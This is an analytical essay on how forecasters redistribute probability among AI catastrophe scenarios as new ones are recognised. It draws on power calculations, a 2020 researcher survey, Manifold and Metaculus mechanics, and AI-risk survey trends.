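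The logarithm of zero is undefined, and some forecasters do give zeros. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, found that between 3% and 6% of forecasts were exactly zero in each of four categories of extinction risk. The paper left them out of its averages on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will not go extinct, although it suggests that these forecasters meant "astronomically low". Leaving out zeros here would hide clear cases of displacement, such as someone cutting A from 1% to zero after reading about a new scenario. Replacing zero with a small number keeps these forecasts in, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Letting people answer "1 in 10,000" would prevent some of the zeros.

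### How many people?

The running example started with 8% for A, 4% for B, 3% for "other" and 85% for "no catastrophe", and the new scenario got 2%. To work out sample sizes, suppose that noise alone gives the change in a person's log ratio between sittings a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of people whose views hadn't changed would then give a second ratio between 0.6 and 1.65 times their first.

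Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. If two patterns predict log ratios that differ by c, the number of people needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / c²

Displacing A lowers the ratio of A to B from 2 to 1.5, so c is 0.288. The other two comparisons use the ratio of A to "no catastrophe".

| Full rescaling against | c | People needed | Total with a comparison group |
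|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of A | 0.288 | 24 | 96 |
| Rescaling within catastrophe | 0.143 | 96 | 384 |
| Addition | 0.024 | about 3,460 | about 13,840 |

Adding a comparison group quadruples the total sample size needed. There are two groups instead of one, and each has to be twice as large because both averages contain noise.

The standard deviation of 0.5 is illustrative but plausible. In the prize experiment by Becker and colleagues, the spread of individual changes works out at very roughly 0.3 to 0.6 in log terms. Those participants gave both sets of estimates in one session, and people who answer months apart would probably vary more. If the standard deviation were 1, every number in the table would be four times as large.

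Question format also affects the noise. AI Impacts found that people who answered with a slider changed their estimates much more, in both directions, than people who typed a number or chose a range, presumably because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place. Showing people their earlier answers would reduce this noise, but it might encourage them to keep ratios they would otherwise have changed.

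A sign test, which counts how many people raised the ratio and how many lowered it, requires no assumption about the size of the changes. But it needs many participants when the split is close to even. When registering the follow-up urn experiment, Becker expected 240 participants to be enough to detect a 55 to 45 split. This looks optimistic, since the usual formula gives about 780 for 80% power.

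Distinguishing full rescaling from addition takes so many participants in the example because the total risk is low and the new scenario is minor. If the new scenario got 10% instead of 2%, about 125 people would be enough without a comparison group. If people started at a total risk of 50% and gave the new scenario 20%, fewer than ten would be enough. A study should therefore recruit people who start with high risk estimates, or choose a new scenario that people are likely to find probable.

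#### Rounding

Rounding to whole percentages makes the two patterns even harder to distinguish. Under full rescaling, the old estimates in the example round to 8%, 4%, 3% and 83%, the same figures as under addition. Surveying more forecasters with the same estimates would not help. When a new scenario gets 2%, a proportional cut changes a whole-number estimate only if the estimate was above 25%.

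Rounding can also make an unchanged ratio appear to change. Under rescaling within catastrophe, A falls to 6.93% and B to 3.47%, still 2 to 1. A person who rounds to whole percentages would report 7% and 3%, a ratio of 2.33 to 1. A one-point change matters a lot when estimates are small. Lowering B from 4% to 3% changes the log ratio by 0.288, as much as displacing A by two points. Asking for decimals would help if people's beliefs are that precise.

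### Finding no change is not enough

Reverse Bayesianism predicts that the ratios won't change, so the results of a small or noisy study will tend to be consistent with it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study couldn't detect one.

Field, for example, gave each expert one of four readings and found no clear effect on their beliefs about AI risk. He took this as a sign that they resist changing perspective. That may well be true, but his study was too small to establish it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, and in the AI example, a test of 22 people would have only about a 27% chance of detecting rescaling within catastrophe.

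In an equivalence test, the researcher presumes that there is a change large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a version called two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses the smallest change that would matter, b, then tests separately whether the data rule out a rise of b or more and a fall of b or more. If both are ruled out, the researcher can conclude that any average change is smaller than b. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the average change lies entirely between −b and b.

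A natural choice for b is the average change that a rival pattern predicts. If the ratio of A to B really is constant, a sample of 26 people would give an 80% chance of ruling out a change as large as displacement of A predicts. For the ratio of A to "no catastrophe", the same chance would require about 105 people to rule out the change predicted by rescaling within catastrophe, and about 3,780 for the change predicted by addition. Halving b quadruples the required sample.

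Bayes factors, which Becker and colleagues used, can also support a conclusion of no change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used them to compare people's ratings before and after they read a "Doomsday" packet about AI. The packet made people view AI's effect on society less positively, but the Bayes factors favoured no change in other ratings, such as how responsible people held users and developers. Most of the remaining results were inconclusive. The advantage of an equivalence test is that b is explicit, so readers can judge whether a change of that size matters.

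Both methods test the average change in log ratios. If some people reduce A more than proportionally to make room for the new scenario and others do the same with B, their changes can cancel and the average can pass the test. A comparison group helps detect this too, because the changes would vary more among people who had met the new scenario than among those who hadn't.

### Three confounds

News that arrives along with a new scenario can change the ratios by itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers from October 2023, the year in which GPT-4 and two well-publicised open letters on AI risk appeared. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, whereas in a similar survey fourteen months earlier the date was 2060. Anyone who learned of a new scenario that year had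 probably also changed their mind about how soon such AI would come, which affects the estimated probability of a takeover more than that of an AI-assisted pandemic. A short gap between the two sets of estimates reduces this problem, and a comparison group removes most of it.

Changes in who answers can look like changes of mind. The 2022 survey covered researchers who had published at two conferences, and the 2023 survey covered six venues, with a response rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues checked some of the answers and found that researchers from the original two conferences had views much like everyone else's. This suggests that adding venues had little effect on the average for those answers, but it doesn't show whether the same individuals answered both surveys or how any of them changed their views. Following the same people only partly solves this, because some drop out. At the Harvard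 event, 40 people answered only before the talk and 24 only after it. If those who found the talk unconvincing left early, the answers from people who responded both times would overstate its effect.

Even a slight change in wording between sittings could easily outweigh the effect of full rescaling, which in the example raises total risk only from 15% to 16.7%. In the 2023 survey, the median probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. When the question specified that the cause was human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, but different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile them. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by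 nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

### Separating awareness from unpacking

A person's total risk estimate may rise because they have recognised a new scenario, or because the questionnaire now lists more scenarios (the unpacking effect). The obvious experiment would add the new scenario to the list for people who hadn't read about it, but the list itself would then make them aware of it. A randomised design can get around this by splitting up a familiar scenario instead. Everyone first estimates A, B, "other" and "no catastrophe". The researcher then assigns them at random to four groups:

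| Group | Reads about | Second questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A disaster unrelated to AI | Same list |
| 2 | A disaster unrelated to AI | A divided into two familiar parts |
| 3 | The new scenario | Same list |
| 4 | The new scenario | New scenario added |

If A is misuse, for example, its two familiar parts might be engineered pandemics and all other misuse. Group 2 learns of no new possibility, so if its total risk rises more than group 1's, the longer list caused the difference.

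Group 3 becomes aware of a new scenario but sees the old list. Suppose its members count the new scenario under "other". Full rescaling then predicts 7.84% for A, 3.92% for B, 4.94% for "other" and 83.3% for "no catastrophe". If the new scenario instead takes its probability only from the catch-all, none of these estimates should differ from group 1's. Comparing group 3 with group 1 therefore shows how people revise when their awareness grows and the list stays the same. The difference between groups 3 and 4 shows what listing the new scenario adds. If that difference is about as large as the one between groups 1 and 2, unpacking is enough to explain it.

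The text about the new scenario should describe what would happen without arguing that it is likely. Otherwise, group 3 will learn reasons to think the scenario likely as well as become aware of it. This is hard to get right. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

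Even a neutral description might make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine. Researchers could check for this by giving the same text to people who already knew the scenario, since it could affect their imagination but not their awareness. At the Harvard event, people who had heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. This gap is consistent with awareness mattering, but newcomers may also be easier to persuade.

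Nobody appears to have run this four-group design on AI risk. The closest studies each have some of the necessary parts:

| Study | Same people before and after | Prior familiarity | Scenario probabilities adding to 100% | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Yes | Not measured | No | Yes, an argument about music |
| Field | Yes | Measured for general concepts | No | Yes, an ordinary news article |
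| Hoes and Gilardi | No, asked only afterwards | Not measured | No | Yes, no headlines |
| Kestin and Soares | Yes | Asked afterwards | No | No |

None of the four studies collected a probability for each scenario, so none can show which old possibilities lost probability to a new one. AI Impacts would have needed the fewest changes. It already had random assignment, a control text and estimates from the same people before and after reading. It could have replaced its single question about total risk with a list of scenarios.

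## What do surveys and markets that list scenarios separately show?

No survey or market that lists AI scenarios separately has shown whether people keep the ratios between their probabilities for old scenarios when they recognise a new one. The most useful survey found that most researchers had lowered their estimate for the oldest scenario on its list, but reverse Bayesianism and several of its rivals predict that. Markets record how probabilities change over time, but on at least two forecasting sites the software can spread probability roughly in proportion, whatever the users believe.

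### A survey of five scenarios

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to take a survey, and 75 replied. The main results came out in 2021. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They then said how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

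- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- The second part of Christiano's post: influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically.
- The first part of the same post: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future.
- War: developments in AI worsen a war between humans.
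- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

There was also a sixth option, "other scenarios". All the answers are conditional shares.

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". The medians can't be read as one typical person's credences, because all six add up to at most 82.5%. The median total for the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control was 50%, although their separate medians add up to no more than 37.5%.

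The means were close to 16.7%, which is what an even split among six options would give each one. People's answers lean towards an even split whatever a list contains, but these means were similar mostly because respondents disagreed about which scenarios were likely. Few can have split their answers evenly, because 96% of them gave 10% or less to at least one scenario and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Every scenario also got 70% or more from at least one respondent.

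The respondents disagreed substantially, but not completely. Their average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the option. That distance would have been about 28 points if they had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

Respondents weren't confident in their own answers either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die). Many might have given noticeably different ratios a week later without learning anything new.

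#### Overlap and the "other" category

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried to keep the scenarios separate. For example, the scenario in the first part of Christiano's post didn't count if "Superintelligence" or the scenario in the second part also happened. But they acknowledged that the scenarios might not be mutually exclusive, and said they would do many things differently in another survey. A country that hastily deploys a hostile superintelligent system during an AI-driven war could fit two categories.

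The survey also defined the catastrophe broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A nuclear war in 2050 would therefore count if a well-designed AI could have prevented it, even if nobody had built one. The surveyors meant to include such cases but agreed that the instructions hadn't made this clear. Respondents who read the question that way may have put these cases under "other", which would help explain why that category came out highest.

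Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind for "other", and most of these had no public write-up. The category therefore held both scenarios that people had already recognised and ones that nobody had yet imagined. This complicates Karni and Vierø's extended theory, in which the residual contains only outcomes that a person can't describe. If one of the unpublished scenarios later became famous, a researcher who had thought of it in 2020 would move it from "other" to its own line without having become aware of anything new.

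The survey also asked people not to estimate scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour. This kept out answers about barely familiar ones, but respondents may therefore have divided their probability among different lists of scenarios.

### Most respondents had lowered one estimate

Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. By 2021, almost all the other scenarios had been prominent for only about four years, so many of the researchers who had been in the field longer must have learned of at least some of them after forming a view about superintelligence. This is probably the closest any published survey comes to providing evidence of how AI researchers revised their probability for an old scenario as new ones arrived.

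It isn't clear whether respondents were thinking of the scenario's plain probability or its conditional share, and this affects which patterns the result fits. In the running example, A can stand for "Superintelligence":

| Pattern | A's probability | A's conditional share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 8% | 53.3% |
| Full rescaling | 7.84% | 46.9% |
| Addition | 8% | 47.1% |
| Rescaling within catastrophe | 6.93% | 46.2% |
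| Displacement of A | 6% | 40% |
| Draw on the catch-all | 8% | 53.3% |

If respondents meant conditional shares, every pattern predicts a fall except a draw on the catch-all "other". If they meant plain probabilities, addition doesn't predict a fall either. So the result counts somewhat against the idea that new scenarios took probability only from "other", at least for the 69%, but it barely distinguishes between the remaining patterns.

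The size of the fall would be more informative. Under full rescaling, each old scenario loses a fraction of its plain probability equal to the combined probability of the new ones, which can't exceed the person's present total risk. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander's post about the survey on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the respondents' median total risk was about 10%. For a respondent at 10%, rescaling alone could therefore have cut the plain probability of "Superintelligence" by at most a tenth, for example from 3% to 2.7%. If that respondent had halved it, something else must have contributed, such as evidence against the scenario.

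Conditional shares can fall much further. Suppose someone started with a total risk of 4%, with "Superintelligence" accounting for 3 percentage points, or 75% of the total. If they then gave new scenarios a probability of 6.25% and rescaled fully, total risk would rise to 10% and the share of "Superintelligence" would drop to 28%. The survey recorded only the direction of the change, so it can't distinguish a large fall from a small one.

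#### Why one scenario isn't enough

Reverse Bayesianism is about the ratio between two old possibilities, and the survey asked about past changes in only one. Here are two invented respondents who started with the same conditional shares:

| Conditional share | Both, on entering the field | Respondent 1 in 2020 | Respondent 2 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Misuse | 20% | 10% | 20% |
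| Other | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| New scenario | not on the list | 50% | 20% |
| Superintelligence to misuse | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both respondents would say they had lowered "Superintelligence" and would report 20% for it in 2020, even though the first rescaled the old scenarios in proportion and the second took all the new scenario's probability from "Superintelligence". A researcher would need their original figures for misuse to tell them apart.

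Even the one comparison the survey asked for depends on memory, because some respondents had to recall an opinion from years earlier that they may never have written down as a number. Respondents had also chosen to work on AI risk, many presumably because the superintelligence scenario alarmed them. Such people would tend to start with unusually high estimates, which often fall over time even when no new scenario appears. Others may have entered the field so recently that they knew all five scenarios from the start. The published summary doesn't break down the 69% by year of entry, or divide the other 31% into those who had raised their estimate and those who hadn't changed it.

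Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found only weak correlations between estimates for pairs of scenarios. If new scenarios had mostly displaced "Superintelligence", we might expect people with low estimates for it to have high estimates for one particular rival. The weak correlations give no sign that many people moved probability from "Superintelligence" to the same rival, but they compare different people at one time rather than the same people at two times.

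Alexander instead noticed that people in government and policy work were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and people in technical work about failures to get AI systems to pursue the right goals. The difference was roughly 10% against 15%. Alexander also concluded that concerns had diversified over the previous few years, which is plausible, but the survey had no earlier round to compare with.

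#### Other scenarios might happen first

The surveyors' explanation for the 69% was that respondents may have come to think other catastrophes were more likely to happen before a superintelligent system could take over. These respondents wouldn't necessarily have lost any confidence in the premises of the superintelligence scenario, such as a very fast improvement in AI capabilities.

If so, the probability given to "Superintelligence" could fall relative to that of an earlier danger for a good reason, as in the invented case of a coup that prevents a later takeover. A survey could check this explanation by also asking how likely "Superintelligence" would be if no other catastrophe came first. Respondents who had only adjusted for the order of events would give the same answer to that question as before, while those who now found the scenario itself less plausible would give a lower one.

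### Later surveys

No later survey appears to have repeated the 2020 questions. The most similar is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts set priorities among dozens of AI risks. In Delphi studies, experts usually answer in rounds and see how the group has responded. Their top priorities included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, power centralisation and false information.

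These categories don't match the ones from 2020. "Dangerous AI capabilities" could contribute to any of the five scenarios, and power centralisation could involve misuse, war or the gradual loss of human influence. An expert can also give two risks high priority, whereas two exclusive scenarios can't both have a conditional share of 70%. The prominence of power centralisation therefore doesn't show that it took probability from "Superintelligence".

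Field's survey includes comments on where catastrophic risk comes from, but no scenario probabilities. One respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms that accumulate. Another pointed to corporations that use AI unethically. These experts clearly had alternatives to AI takeover in mind, but the comments don't show when they first thought of them or what they believed before.

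If researchers repeated the 2020 survey with the old list, it would not list the two 2025 scenarios separately. Gradual disempowerment would fall largely under the first part of Christiano's post, and AI-enabled coups would fall under misuse.

### A market on why AI might go well

Prediction markets can supply many more readings than a survey that runs once. On Manifold, people bet a play currency called mana. A share in an answer pays one mana if the answer is right, so traders read a price of 0.2 mana as a probability of 20%. The creator of a multiple-choice market can make the answers' probabilities add up to 100% or leave them independent.

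The best-known Manifold market that lists AI scenarios, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, is about success. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in it what the reason would be if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) turned out acceptably. An "okay" outcome must achieve at least 20% of the best possible future's value, without death or another awful fate for the people alive at the time. The market lists fifteen reasons, labelled A to O, plus a joke answer and a catch-all for something wonderful that fits none of the others. According to a note on the catch-all, its meaning may change if someone adds more options.

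Reverse Bayesianism would apply to reasons for success as it would to scenarios for catastrophe. If people thought of a sixteenth reason, the probabilities of the first fifteen should keep the same ratios to one another. But the list does not appear to gain a reason across the six snapshots below, so the prices show how much the ratios move without one. The snapshots are undated, and the table orders them by number of traders.

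| Answer | 553 traders | 559 | 578 | 582 | 585 | 593 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. Training an AI to be kind simply works | 23% | 17% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| C. Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky expects | 8% | 15% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| I. Progress is gradual enough to fix problems on the way | 5% | 8% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| E. An unalignable AI's strange goals happen to suit us | 1% | 3% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 33% | 1.3% |
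| Catch-all | 8% | 8% | 12% | 9% | 8% | 16% |
| Ratio of J to C | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The five Manifold snapshots after the first show a clarification of answer E dated 2 July 2025, so they were taken that day or later.

The ratio of J to C more than halved, doubled, nearly halved again and then doubled again. In the running example, displacement lowered the ratio of A to B from 2 to 1.5. Four of the five changes in the table are larger than that on a log scale. If someone had added a new reason between two of these snapshots, nobody could have distinguished its effect from the effect of ordinary trading.

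Answer E is the most extreme case. It rose from 1.5% when the Manifold market had 582 traders to 33% when it had 585. If the other answers had fallen proportionally, each would have lost about a third of its probability. Several did, but J rose from 17% to 18%, and an answer in which early AI systems work honestly with humans on alignment fell from 11% to 1%. At 593 traders, E was back at 1.3%. A few large bets probably caused the spike. One trader described buying E up from 1% to 8% on a theory about what superintelligent systems might value, and another complained that the probabilities were very easy to move.

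A smaller copy of the market, which explicitly allows people to bet against an answer, had different odds. Its 13 traders on Manifold put J at 4% and C at 8%, a ratio of 0.5, and gave the highest probability, 20%, to the discovery of a new and safer kind of AI. Both markets list the same reasons in almost the same words, so the difference must come from who traded, when they traded and how much they bet.

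### How Manifold makes room for a new answer

Some Manifold markets let people add answers while trading continues. These markets are an imperfect natural experiment on awareness growth. A new possibility appears at a known moment, when the old answers already have prices, but Manifold's software sets the new answer's opening price and changes the old prices before any trader has reacted.

The details are in *create-answer-cpmm.ts*, the file that handles new answers, in a version from May 2024. For each answer, an automated market maker holds a pool of "yes" shares and a pool of "no" shares. The answer's probability is the number of "no" shares divided by the total. When the answers have to add up to 100%, one of them must be "Other", and the software makes room for a new answer as follows:

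1. The person who adds the answer pays a fee in mana.
2. The software combines the fee with the pools for "Other" and uses the result to set up separate pools for the new answer and "Other".
3. The probabilities now add up to more than 100%, so the software bets against all the answers equally until the sum is back to 100%.
4. Anyone who held "yes" shares in "Other" receives the same number of "yes" shares in the new answer.

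In the fourth step, Manifold treats the new answer as a refinement of the catch-all "Other" for the purpose of payouts. Someone who had already bet on "Other" still wins if either the new answer or the remaining "Other" turns out to be right. Someone who had bet against "Other" receives "yes" shares in all the older answers but not the new one, so their bet also keeps its meaning.

The prices behave differently. Suppose A is at 50%, B at 30% and "Other" at 20%, with 200 "yes" shares and 50 "no" shares in the pools for "Other". Someone adds an answer for a fee of 25 mana. The formulas give the new answer 175 "yes" shares and 25 "no" shares, a probability of 12.5%. The pools for "Other" end up exactly as they were, at 20%. The sum is now 112.5%, and the software has to remove the excess. If the old answers all have equally deep pools, and the software buys the same number of "no" shares in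 every answer, the result is:

| Answer | Before | After the software's bets | Full rescaling | Draw on the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 26.5% | 26.8% | 30% |
| Other | 20% | 17.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |
| New answer | not on the list | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The new prices are within about half a percentage point of full rescaling, and far from what they would be if the new scenario's probability had been taken from the catch-all. A researcher who compared prices just before and just after the scenario was added would find the ratios almost unchanged, and could easily conclude that the traders had followed reverse Bayesianism, even though no trader had yet expressed an opinion.

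The new answer's probability is also artificial. If "Other" had been at 80%, A at 12% and B at 8%, the same fee would have given the new answer an opening price of about 41%, even if nobody took it seriously. The old answers would again have lost probability in very roughly the proportions that full rescaling requires.

Traders can correct these prices immediately, and probably do in a busy market, but in a quiet one the opening prices may last for weeks. The software also records its automatic bets against the answers under the name of whoever added the new answer, so a study of individual traders could mistake them for that person's opinions. Each record includes the time and the probability before and after the bet, so researchers who know about the automatic bets could separate their effects from later trades.

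Not every market has worked this way. In a comment on *When will Manifold Markets allow users to partially resolve multiple choice markets*, Manifold user Floris van Doorn explained that markets with addable answers came to require an "Other" answer. Van Doorn gave this as an example of a feature that was incompatible with older markets, which Manifold couldn't simply move to the new system. Anyone studying an old market would need to know which rules applied when each answer was added.

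#### Answers from users

In a second version of Yudkowsky's market, users submit the answers. In one snapshot on Manifold, with 349 traders, the leading answer was "We create a truth economy", at 15%, which linked to a market by a user called Krantz. "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" was second at 14%, and an answer about Yudkowsky's mistakes failing to cancel out was third at 12%. The top answers therefore reflect who submitted answers and bet on them more than any shared view of how AI might go well.

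Serious answers in the twin market overlap. In one, humanity coordinates to prevent potentially unsafe AI, and in another, an indefinite global moratorium stops anyone from ever building artificial general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes the same problem in a market about why OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Users added slightly reworded versions of existing answers, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", and the market was uninformative for a time.

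Near-duplicates are a poor test of reverse Bayesianism because they aren't new possibilities. If someone adds a reworded version of A, the new answer's probability should come from A's, and the ratio of A to B should fall. But the software takes probability from all the answers, so a duplicate of A lowers the price of B until traders correct it, although nobody has learned anything about B.

Markets with independent answers have the opposite problem. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had eight traders and thirteen answers, with Anthropic at 55%, Google DeepMind at 35% and seven others at 28% each. The thirteen prices add up to 370%, although the rules say the market resolves to the organisation most responsible. When answers don't have to add up to 100%, adding one doesn't force the others down. Traders would then seem to have added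 the new scenario's probability to the old total, because of a setting the creator chose.

### Metaculus and the auto-sum button

Metaculus forecasters state probabilities instead of trading shares, which ought to make their revisions easier to interpret. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities must add up to 100%, and Metaculus introduced an "Auto-sum" button to help with this. If a forecaster's numbers add up to 98.5%, the button distributes the missing 1.5% across the options in proportion to their current probabilities.

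Suppose the forecaster from the running example has entered 8% for A, 4% for B, 3% for "other" and 85% for no catastrophe when a fifth option appears. They enter 2% for it and leave the rest unchanged, so the total is 102%. Metaculus's announcement gives an example only of a shortfall, but if the button handles an excess in the same way, one click changes the entries to 7.84%, 3.92%, 2.94%, 83.33% and 1.96%. The result matches full rescaling exactly, even though the forecaster may not have thought about the old options at all.

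The forecaster might agree with the result, but the saved forecast would be the same whether they had carefully decided to keep every ratio or only wanted to clear the error message. A study using such a form would have to record what people typed before they pressed the button, or make them correct the sum by hand.

The button can also obscure a deliberate departure from the rule. Suppose the forecaster lowers A from 8% to 6% because the new option resembles it, but gives the new option only 1%. The button would add most of the missing percentage point to "no catastrophe", by far the largest option. The ratio of A to B would still show the displacement, but total risk would fall slightly even though the forecaster didn't choose to lower it.

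### Bets that nobody can collect

Markets on bad outcomes seem closer to the question of how people divide the risk of catastrophe among scenarios. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* presents several Manifold markets, including one on how AI would kill everyone if it did. At the time, the most likely answer was a "slow squeeze", or gradual monopolisation of resources, and the second most likely was an engineered pandemic.

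A commenter on that post objected that such markets are really "mana-weighted polls", because many of the traders can never benefit from being right. In an ordinary market, someone who knows that an answer is underpriced can buy it and profit when the question resolves. If a market resolves only after everyone has died, nobody can collect that profit, so a trader who knows how AI would kill everyone has no more to gain than one who picks at random.

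Markets on whether extinction will happen at all have a related problem. A trader with the username scrooge mcduck points out that people who bet on extinction would be dead if they won. Those who bet against it can collect their mana, but only after waiting years for a smaller return than they could get elsewhere. Prices in both kinds of market therefore depend on the opinions traders want to express, or on what they expect others to pay.

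A trader in Yudkowsky's market made the same complaint about it, but the complaint is weaker there because the traders are alive to collect if the outcome is okay. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance of an okay outcome, and that if it happens, J is twice as likely as C to be the reason. The expected value of a share in J is then 40% times the probability of J given an okay outcome, and the same 40% applies to C. J is still worth twice as much as C, so the chance that nobody collects shouldn't distort the ratios between answers.

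Other features of that market might distort its prices. It may not resolve for decades, and several answers could be true at once. In a separate market, Manifold users gave a 29% chance that this one would end without a valid resolution, in which case everyone gets their mana back. Until the market ends, traders can profit mainly by selling to someone else at a higher price. One trader called an answer overpriced but described the market as a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people bet on what others will favour. A new answer could therefore change the prices of the old ones because traders expect it to be popular, whether or not they find it plausible.

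The answers in Kendiukhov's market also describe ways of killing people, and the same way could occur in more than one scenario. Terrorists who misuse AI could cause an engineered pandemic, but so could a system that takes over suddenly, or AI systems that already run most of the economy. If the price of the pandemic answer fell after a new scenario was published, we couldn't tell from that which of the old scenarios had lost probability.

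## Did total risk estimates rise as new scenarios were recognised?

Estimates of total AI risk have mostly stayed flat. In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though Christiano's two-part post and Critch's multi-agent stories both came out between the first two surveys. This is only weak evidence against full rescaling, because if researchers had given a new scenario a 1% probability, their total estimates would have risen by less than surveys of this size can detect.

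### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asking when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and what risks they saw in it. Later surveys chose their respondents differently, so the comparable figures begin in 2016.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions. Both surveys went to researchers who had recently published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

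Respondents were asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2022, the same as in 2016 (Grace, 2022).

Grace came to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so the 2022 survey added the two questions about extinction or disempowerment mentioned earlier, one on any future AI advances and one on loss of control. The 2023 survey kept both and added a version limited to the next 100 years. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were not yet out in October 2025, when Grace (2025) answered questions about the method in *FAQ*.

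Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar survey in late 2019 and found a median of 2% for the "extremely bad" outcome (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They contacted new researchers and recontacted the 2016 respondents.

### A tournament and an expert panel

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 forecasters. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the experts estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters estimated 0.38%.

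A follow-up in April and May 2023 brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute explains that it recruited them because they disagreed strongly, so an average of their estimates wouldn't represent forecasters in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates from the institute's expert panel, which began in the summer of 2025 and is due to run for three years. Panellists estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They answered once assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains only a capable assistant, and once assuming that it progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

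The table puts these figures beside the dates of the published scenarios:

| Date | Who answered, or what appeared | Question | Median (mean, where available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | **New scenario:** sudden takeover | | |
| 2016 | AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome | 5% |
| March 2019 | **New scenarios:** the two parts of *What failure looks like* | | |
| Late 2019 | 373 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome, different definitions | 2% |
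| March 2021 | **New scenario:** multi-agent failure | | |
| Mid-2022 | 559 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome | 5% (14%) |
| Mid-2022 | 149 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 5% (15.7%) |
| Mid-2022 | 162 AI researchers | The same, through loss of control | 10% (20.5%) |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
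| October 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome | 5% (9%) |
| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 5% (16.2%) |
| October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, through loss of control | 10% (19.4%) |
| October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% (14.4%) |
| 2025 | **New scenarios:** gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups | | |
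| May–June 2026 | Panel experts | Over 10% of people die by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | Panel experts | Over 10% of people die by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

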